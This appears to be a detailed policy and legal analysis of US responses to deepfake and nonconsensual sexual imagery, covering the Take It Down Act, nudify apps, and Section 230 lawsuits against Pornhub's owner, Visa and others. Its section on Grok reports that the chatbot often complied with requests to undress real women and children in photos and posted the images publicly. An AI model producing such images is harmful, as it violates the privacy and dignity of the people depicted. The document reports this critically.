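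The column may have added to the pressure, but the lobbying began earlier, and Google had told Kristof in March that new safeguards were on the way. The July announcement also came about three weeks after a *Wired* investigation. According to Tech Policy Press, former employees told *Wired* that their superiors had repeatedly refused to use StopNCII, a system that even Pornhub used to detect copies of images victims had flagged. Google's changes show that publicity can get a large company to act when it faces little risk of damages, but they left gaps. The Fuller Project later reported that research by Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organization, found Google lagging in dealing with nudify sites.

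The attorneys general of 47 US states and territories made the same complaint in a letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo on August 22, 2025. They pointed out that the companies restricted results for people asking how to kill themselves or build a bomb, but gave people looking for deepfake tools lists of the most popular ones. Kristof had made the comparison with suicide searches twice, though the officials did not cite him.

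In a second letter that day, the attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to stop serving sellers of deepfakes and of the tools that make them. They cited Mastercard's withdrawal from Pornhub in 2020 as an example of what payment companies could do, a parallel Kristof had not drawn.

The letters asked for information and a commitment to do more, without setting a deadline or threatening to sue. One payment company replied that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity on our network," Payments Dive reported. That reply does not make clear what the company would do about a nudify app in a state where running one is legal.

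### The Take It Down and DEFIANCE Acts

Congress chose a different remedy from the one Kristof wanted. The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report. Indicator notes that they must also remove identical copies.

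The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, and victims cannot sue under it. Hindi gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid reports could therefore owe about $53 million, so the rule can give a large company much the same financial incentive as damages would. But the money goes to the government, and the pressure depends on whether the commission is willing to bring cases. Victims still have to find each image, report it, and start again when it reappears elsewhere.

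Early evidence on the law's effect is discouraging. One of the largest deepfake sites closed within a week of the House vote on April 28, 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the vote was the reason. The closure is an example of an intermediary's power over a site, but it did not reduce the activity researchers measured elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* compared the deepfake sections of three other forums with the rest of those forums. On one, the deepfake section gained an average of 737 more posts a week than expected from the comparison, although the rise had begun before the vote. On another forum's request board, 86 percent of 1,000 sampled posts were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and coworkers.

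The data end in September 2025, eight months before the 48-hour rule took effect, so they cannot show whether compulsory removal works. They do show that a new criminal law and the loss of one site did not discourage users, which is consistent with Kristof's doubts about enforcement.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue anyone who made, distributed or solicited a sexual deepfake of them, or possessed it intending to distribute it, but not the platform that carried it. They could recover up to $250,000. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). By July the House had not voted on it, Riverfront Times reported in *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*.

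Under such a law, Mani might have sued the boys in her class, if they or their families could pay damages. Liu would first have had to find out who was behind 832 links.

### Grok and the making of images

The uproar that preceded the Senate vote concerned Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk announced that Grok could edit images (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*). Users began asking it to undress real women and children in photographs, and it often did. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many such images Grok had made and posted. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number that showed women at 1.8 million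 or more.

Making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to require finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the fake in private, and posting it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that Grok combined these steps. A user could reply to a woman's photograph on X with a request, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. The researchers collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27, 2026, and examined some 50,000 in which it had made an image. About 3 percent of those contained a sexualized image of a real person made without consent, and nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. The study began after the January outcry, so it measures what continued once xAI was under scrutiny. The percentage is an estimate because the researchers used an AI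 model, with human checks, to sort the conversations.

Section 230 applies differently to Grok because Grok generates the deepfake, while X only hosts deepfakes that users upload and Google helps people find them. A victim can therefore argue that xAI is itself a content provider, which Section 230 does not protect, and is liable for the image. The company could reply that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction. But the photograph showed a clothed woman, and Grok added the part that harmed her, so the victim has the better argument.

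Grok also weakens Kristof's view that AI companies are less culpable than Google, because it makes fakes and posts them on a social network affiliated with its developer. His view made sense for developers whose models were misused by others on sites the developers did not control.

State governments were the first to test xAI's responsibility. Virginia and Oregon sued its parent company, SpaceX, in November 2026 over sexualized images made with Grok, according to Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*. Minnesota went further and, since August 1, 2026, has banned anyone who controls a website, app or other service in the state from letting users nudify images with it. Victims can sue violators for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology*.

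This is close to the civil liability Kristof called for, but it applies to different companies. The Minnesota Legislature (2026) stated in the law that it leaves Section 230 unchanged, as a state must. A Minnesotan in Mani's position could sue the maker of the nudify app if she could identify the maker, but the state law gives her no way around Section 230 to sue a search engine that led the boys to the app.

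xAI sued to block the law five days before it took effect. FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company* quotes its complaint that the law is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech." The company also said that it already prohibited such images and had sued users who evaded its controls. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* had foreseen a constitutional challenge, because the law restricts access to software instead of punishing what a person does with it. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images, and that it had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The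 ruling leaves the free-speech question open.

### App stores

Many nudify apps reach their users through Apple and Google, two companies that are easy to sue. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, although both companies prohibit them, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reported that these apps had brought in more than $117 million and that the stores took a cut. In April the group found that the stores' own advertisements and search suggestions sometimes led people to the apps, according to an announcement by Campaign for Accountability. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* put the lifetime revenue of the apps in the April report at $122 million.

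Sherman, of the campaign group UltraViolet Action, cites a far larger figure from the same watchdog, $3.9 billion in combined revenue for Apple and Google, but that total includes Grok as a nudify app. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the public conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected produced a sexualized image of the kind they studied. People may use the app differently in private, but we cannot simply treat most of what they pay for Grok as income from deepfakes.

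The smaller figures are more useful for understanding incentives. If the stores kept 30 percent, an assumed rate, their share of $122 million would be about $37 million over the apps' lifetimes. That is very little for Apple and Google, so even a modest risk of damages could outweigh the revenue from keeping the apps. The main expense of removing them would be finding the ones that hide what they do. Apple tightened its rules in October 2026 to ban nudify apps that pose as ordinary photo editors. About two weeks later, Sherman notes, *Wired* reported on a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes.

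## Lawsuits and proposals to narrow Section 230, 2021 to 2026

Serena Fleites, whose story Kristof told in "The Children of Pornhub", had been suing MindGeek and Visa for almost three years when he asked Congress in March 2024 to let victims sue technology companies. She is one of several people who have tried to sue despite Section 230, without Congress amending it. Judges let some of the cases against Pornhub go ahead but dismissed similar claims against OnlyFans and XVideos.

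### How Fleites got past Section 230

Fleites sued in federal court in Los Angeles in June 2021. She alleges that a MindGeek employee reviewed the video of her at 13 before it went online. It had 400,000 views by the time she found it. Posing as her mother, she asked the company to remove it, and MindGeek took two weeks to reply and two more to take it down. Copies kept appearing, and one reached 2.7 million views. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that such allegations are true, so the rulings in her favor only allow her to try to prove them.

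On September 26, 2025, Judge Wesley Hsu refused to dismiss most of the case against MindGeek. His *Order re MindGeek's Motion to Dismiss*, reproduced by FindLaw, bases the decision on whether the company helped to develop the illegal content. A site helps to develop content if it "contributes materially" to what makes it unlawful, but not if it merely offers neutral tools that people misuse. Fleites alleged that MindGeek's staff added tags likely to attract people looking for CSAM and edited titles to remove words that would have alerted the police. Hsu held that a company that did this would be a content provider and that Section 230 would not protect it.

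MindGeek made a good counterargument that the videos were already illegal when users uploaded them, so nothing the company did afterward could have made them illegal. Hsu answered that MindGeek had added to the "value" of the material by driving traffic to it. That reply is weak because the test concerns what makes a video unlawful, and a tag that draws viewers does not make it unlawful. The allegation about deleted words is more serious, and it resembles what Senate investigators found at Backpage.

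Treating MindGeek as a content provider helps Fleites more than FOSTA would. To use FOSTA in California's federal courts, she would have to show that MindGeek itself violated the criminal trafficking law, which requires actual knowledge. If MindGeek counts as a content provider, Section 230 doesn't block any of her claims, including those under state privacy law. For the trafficking claim, she needs to show only that the company benefited from a venture that it "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking.

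### What a payment company must have known and done

Visa's position is different because it never handled the videos. On July 29, 2022, Judge Cormac Carney, who had the case before Hsu, refused to dismiss Visa from it, citing the *Times* report in his ruling. A lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation explained in the group's *Visa Must Face Lawsuit from Sex Trafficking Survivor, Judge Rules* that Fleites could now demand documents and testimony from Visa but still had to prove her case.

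Within days of the preliminary court ruling, Visa stopped letting advertisers use its cards at TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising arm, which it had kept serving for some 20 months after Kristof's column. The ruling also brought Visa new bad publicity, which may have influenced the decision, but the timing is good evidence for Kristof's belief that the risk of damages changes what companies do.

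Hsu dismissed every claim against Visa on the day he ruled on MindGeek, finding that passive commercial conduct did not amount to conspiracy, according to Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025). Fleites and the plaintiffs in 14 related cases filed new complaints in December. They now alleged that Visa had given Pornhub preferential treatment while knowing it hosted widespread illegal content, according to Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026). Their lawyer, Michael Bowe, told Payments Dive that Visa had excused MindGeek from its merchant standards because of the volume of transactions.

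Hsu found that sufficient and, on July 9, 2026, let the federal trafficking conspiracy claim and a claim under California's unfair-competition law proceed. He permanently dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim. Visa argued that it had not directly caused the plaintiffs' injuries, but Hsu found that it had "provided the financial infrastructure to sustain" MindGeek's operations. Two weeks later he refused to punish the plaintiffs' lawyers for what Visa called baseless allegations.

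One way for a plaintiff to sue a company such as Visa under the trafficking law is to claim that it benefited from taking part in a trafficking venture. She only has to show that the company should have known about the trafficking, but she must also connect the company to the trafficker, normally through a continuous business relationship. Hsu treats the people who uploaded the videos as the traffickers, and a card network has no obvious relationship with them.

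Alternatively, she can claim that the company conspired with MindGeek. She then doesn't need to link the company to the uploaders, but showing that it should have known of the wrongdoing is no longer enough. She must show that it actually knew, agreed to join in, and intended to help.

The claims against Colbeck, one of MindGeek's lenders, failed on both points. Colbeck, an investment firm, arranged loans to MindGeek in 2011 and 2013 at interest rates above 20 percent. Fleites alleged that Colbeck had learned about the CSAM from its research before lending and from regular company reports. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on July 20, Hsu found no relationship between Colbeck and the uploaders. He also found that the plaintiffs had not identified any report that would have told Colbeck of a plan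 to profit from CSAM. He had dismissed Colbeck once before, along with another lender, Redwood, in the court's *Amended Order re Colbeck and Redwood Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

A company that bends its own rules for a customer it knows to be breaking the law looks more like a participant than one that supplies an ordinary service. This seems to be the difference between Visa and the lenders. The trafficking claims against Colbeck failed because they did not meet the trafficking law's requirements, so the amendment Kristof wants would not have saved them. Narrowing Section 230 would mainly expose hosts and search engines to liability.

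### The Alabama class action

Two women brought a broader case against MindGeek in Alabama in 2021 on behalf of everyone who had appeared on its sites as a minor. One said a man had drugged and raped her when she was 16, filmed it, and uploaded the videos under a profit-sharing agreement with Pornhub.

Judge Scott Coogler refused to dismiss the case in February 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Memorandum of Opinion and Order* (2022) recounts the plaintiffs' claim that Pornhub shaped what users uploaded by making them choose tags from its own list, suggesting related ones, and giving them a 40-page guide to making money on the site. The plaintiffs said some suggested tags pointed to minors, and they cited Kristof's column for the number of videos that such words brought up. Coogler concluded that Pornhub had materially contributed to illegal content, so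 he didn't need to decide what FOSTA required.

He certified the class on December 19, 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, *Order Granting Class Cert*, 2023). Exactly a year later, he refused to decide the case without a trial. By then he had evidence as well as allegations. Pornhub created a thumbnail for every video, and a team checked and added tags. One employee told an uploader that the company had probably taken down a video because two of its tags suggested a minor, and offered to delete one of those tags so the video could go back up.

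Eric Goldman, the law professor who had testified against FOSTA, thinks Coogler was wrong. In *Section 230 Immunizes OnlyFans for User-Uploaded Video (Again)*, he objects that the ruling punishes Pornhub for moderating, since the more a site does to check and organize videos, the more it appears to have helped create them. Coogler also relied on a decision about TikTok from a federal appeals court whose rulings do not bind courts in Alabama. A new judge took over the case and refused Pornhub an early appeal in May 2025. Goldman called the case "an outlier" in *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM* (2025).

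Goldman is right about the thumbnails, which almost every video site makes. But the employee who offered to delete a tag was not moderating in any useful sense, because if the video showed a minor, deleting the tag would have removed a warning and left the video up.

A filing error at the Alabama court made thousands of pages of Pornhub's internal documents public. Kristof (2025) reported in *Documents show why we shouldn't trust porn firms* that some employees joked about what was on the site. Another wrote that there was "A LOT of very, very obvious and disturbing CSAM here." In May 2020, Pornhub had 706,000 videos available that users had flagged for showing rape, assaults on children, or other problems. The documents suggest that it did not necessarily review a video until users had flagged it at least 16 times. Pornhub also restricted flagging to registered users, and someone wrote in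 an internal message that this would "greatly reduce overall flag volume".

The 706,000 flagged videos may include some that users flagged mistakenly or for lesser reasons, so the figure is not a count of abusive videos. It equals about 5 percent of the 13.5 million videos searchable that December. The threshold of 16 flags is more damaging, because the company chose it and it contradicts the impression Pornhub gave in 2020 that it screened everything carefully. The messages show that at least some employees knew the site carried CSAM. FOSTA, however, requires that the company knew about the trafficking of a particular woman, and the messages do not show that.

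Executives told Kristof they could not comment on the documents or the litigation, but said the company, now called Aylo, had since tightened its policies. Kristof agreed that there seemed to have been "significant improvement". Most of the documents date from 2020 or earlier, so they cannot be used to test that claim. In *‘He used Pornhub as the gun’*, an investigation for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, Kenner (2026) used court filings to show that the company had let abusive videos spread even after victims and the police flagged them.

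In August 2026 Aylo agreed to pay $120 million to settle the Alabama case and a similar class action in California. The class includes anyone who was under 18 in a video or image available on the company's sites between February 2011 and December 2024. Aylo will pay $25 million in 2026 and the rest in six annual installments, according to 404 Media's *Pornhub's Parent Company to Pay $120 Million*. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in Pollock Cohen's *Pornhub To Pay $120 Million To End Child Abuse Content Cases* (2026) that Aylo also promised substantial changes to its sites. A judge has since given the settlement preliminary approval, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

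This case has come closer than any other to the result Kristof wants, in which a large intermediary pays the people in the videos. The installments average about $16 million a year, or roughly 3 percent of $500 million, the plaintiffs' minimum figure for the company's annual revenue. If 10,000 people claimed equal shares, each would get $12,000 before lawyers' fees.

Finet, writing for FindLaw, saw the deal as a sign that adult sites may be moving away from Section 230 as a defense. The deal may equally have been a way to avoid the cost of a trial and keep documents from a jury. The plaintiffs had reason to settle too, because no appeals court had reviewed Coogler's reasoning and most other judges disagreed with it.

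In September 2025, before the victims' lawsuits were resolved, Aylo settled a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission and Utah. The commission alleged that Aylo had violated consumer protection law by allowing CSAM and nonconsensual pornography, according to mesazona's *A Canadian tribunal’s $72,000 fine against X for refusing to* (2025).

### Courts that ruled the other way

In January 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a woman's claims against OnlyFans, a subscription site. Two men had raped her, and one of them sold a video of the rape there. The judge held that OnlyFans did not help create the illegal content by verifying the man's account and promoting his videos, because it treated all its users' videos alike.

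The judge distinguished the Alabama case because Pornhub had allegedly reviewed and approved every video. This distinction gives some support to Goldman's complaint, since a site can be safer in court if it reviews less content.

Pornhub has won a Section 230 case in South Carolina. Women who had been secretly filmed in a college locker room sued it and other companies after the videos appeared online. The judge ruled for the sites before trial because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of the sites contributed to what made the videos illegal, according to internetcases' *Claims against porn sites dismissed because of Section 230 immunity*. The women have appealed to the federal appeals court in Richmond, and *Redacted Page-Proof Brief of Appellants* (Bell and Sulpizio, 2026) sets out their case.

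On August 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for XVideos, the Czech-owned rival that Kristof attacked in 2021, in *Jane Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic*. The plaintiff, a victim of child sex trafficking, said she had repeatedly asked the company since at least 2017 to remove videos of her abuse. Two of the three judges held that tags, thumbnails, recommendations, and revenue sharing were neutral tools, whereas Judge Coogler had counted tags and thumbnails against Pornhub.

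The majority also rejected her FOSTA claim. She had asked the company to take the videos down, but did not allege that she had told it about the trafficking before her lawyer wrote in 2020. XVideos then removed the videos. A company that "turned a blind eye" was not liable, because FOSTA requires actual knowledge and active help.

Judge Sidney Fitzwater dissented on the trafficking claim, citing her allegations that the company had shared profits with the channel that distributed her videos and had continued to do so after removing them as CSAM. He considered this active participation, which distinguished XVideos from an ordinary social network. His argument is persuasive on participation but less so on knowledge, because he had to infer that a company told about CSAM also knew about the trafficking behind it. The decision is not binding precedent, but MindGeek can cite it against Fleites,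 whose case is in the same circuit. Hsu had distinguished the lower court's ruling partly because MindGeek's own staff allegedly edited the tags.

The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Doe v. X*, in which two people sued Twitter over sexual videos of them as minors. They alleged that Twitter at first refused to remove the videos, then did so nine days after they contacted it, once a federal agent had intervened. By then, they said, the videos had more than 167,000 views. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their trafficking claim because Twitter could avoid benefiting from the videos only by removing posts, which is a publisher's job.

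Senator Hawley urged the Supreme Court to take the case (*Hawley Amicus Brief*, 2026). He argued that Section 230 abolished liability for publishers but not for distributors, such as booksellers, who have traditionally been liable for material they know is unlawful. That reading would give victims much of what Kristof wants without amending Section 230. On May 18, 2026, the Court refused to hear the case, without endorsing either side.

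On August 10 of that year, the Ninth Circuit helped plaintiffs by ruling that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. A company with immunity from suit can usually appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss a case, but one with only a defense must normally wait until the case ends, which gives it more reason to settle.

### Three ways to amend Section 230

The narrowest version of the amendment Kristof wants would follow FOSTA's model and add an exception for intimate-image abuse. The women in the locker-room case could then sue the sites under ordinary privacy or negligence law, but they would still have to prove a violation.

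The XVideos case shows how much the wording would matter. If Congress copied FOSTA's knowledge standard, a victim who asked a site to remove a video without explaining the crime behind it might lose again. Congress could instead make a site liable if it ignored a valid report of the kind the Take It Down Act already defines. Techdirt's main fear about SESTA was that sites would avoid liability by declining to look for abuse, but they could not avoid this liability that way.

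Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, objects that Section 230 mainly helps sites by letting them cheaply end lawsuits they would eventually win. Without it, a small site may have to pay for months of document requests, or delete anything that draws a complaint. The writer Cory Doctorow adds that a company the size of Facebook can afford the lawyers and filters, so more liability protects it from smaller rivals. Fleites's case supports their point about cost. Five years after she sued, the docket had more than 700 entries and there had been no trial.

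Plaintiffs also try to use exceptions to Section 230 for claims that the exceptions were not written to cover. Goldman describes plaintiffs who tried to use FOSTA against Apple because people could store CSAM in encrypted files that Apple could not read. The judge dismissed the claim, but Apple still had to pay lawyers to fight it.

Reformers can reply that few small sites host sexual images, and that removing an image after a valid report takes little effort. Many of the worst sites are also small, so an exemption by size would protect deepfake sites and forums devoted to stolen private pictures along with hobbyist sites.

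Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, would make Section 230's protection conditional on platforms taking reasonable steps to address illegal activity that causes serious harm. A court might expect steps like those Kristof demanded of Pornhub in 2020. OnlyFans might have to show that it checked the seller's identity and the consent of everyone in a video.

Masnick's objection is strongest against this version. Judges can seldom decide what was reasonable without evidence, so even a careful site might have to go through most of a lawsuit to prove it was careful. Citron answers that the duty can vary with a site's size and resources, and that Congress can spell out the steps. A clear list would let a judge dismiss a weak case early, but companies would then have little reason to do anything not on it.

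Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham have proposed repealing Section 230 after a deadline to force technology companies to negotiate a replacement, because Congress has not agreed on one while the companies are content with the present law. Repeal without a replacement could bring back the problem that Section 230 was written to solve. In the 1990s, New York courts held that CompuServe was not responsible for its users' posts because it did not filter them, but that Prodigy was liable because it did filter and had missed something.

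Repeal would also remove a restaurant-review site's or hobby forum's protection against defamation suits unrelated to sexual abuse. Supporters of repeal can answer that judges would still dismiss baseless claims and that the First Amendment would still protect lawful speech. But those defenses often take longer and cost more than Section 230 does, and if negotiations over a replacement failed, the smallest sites would be the least able to pay for them. The companies with the most lobbyists would also have the most influence over any replacement. Kristof's aim of letting victims sue over sexual images does not require putting these other protections at risk.
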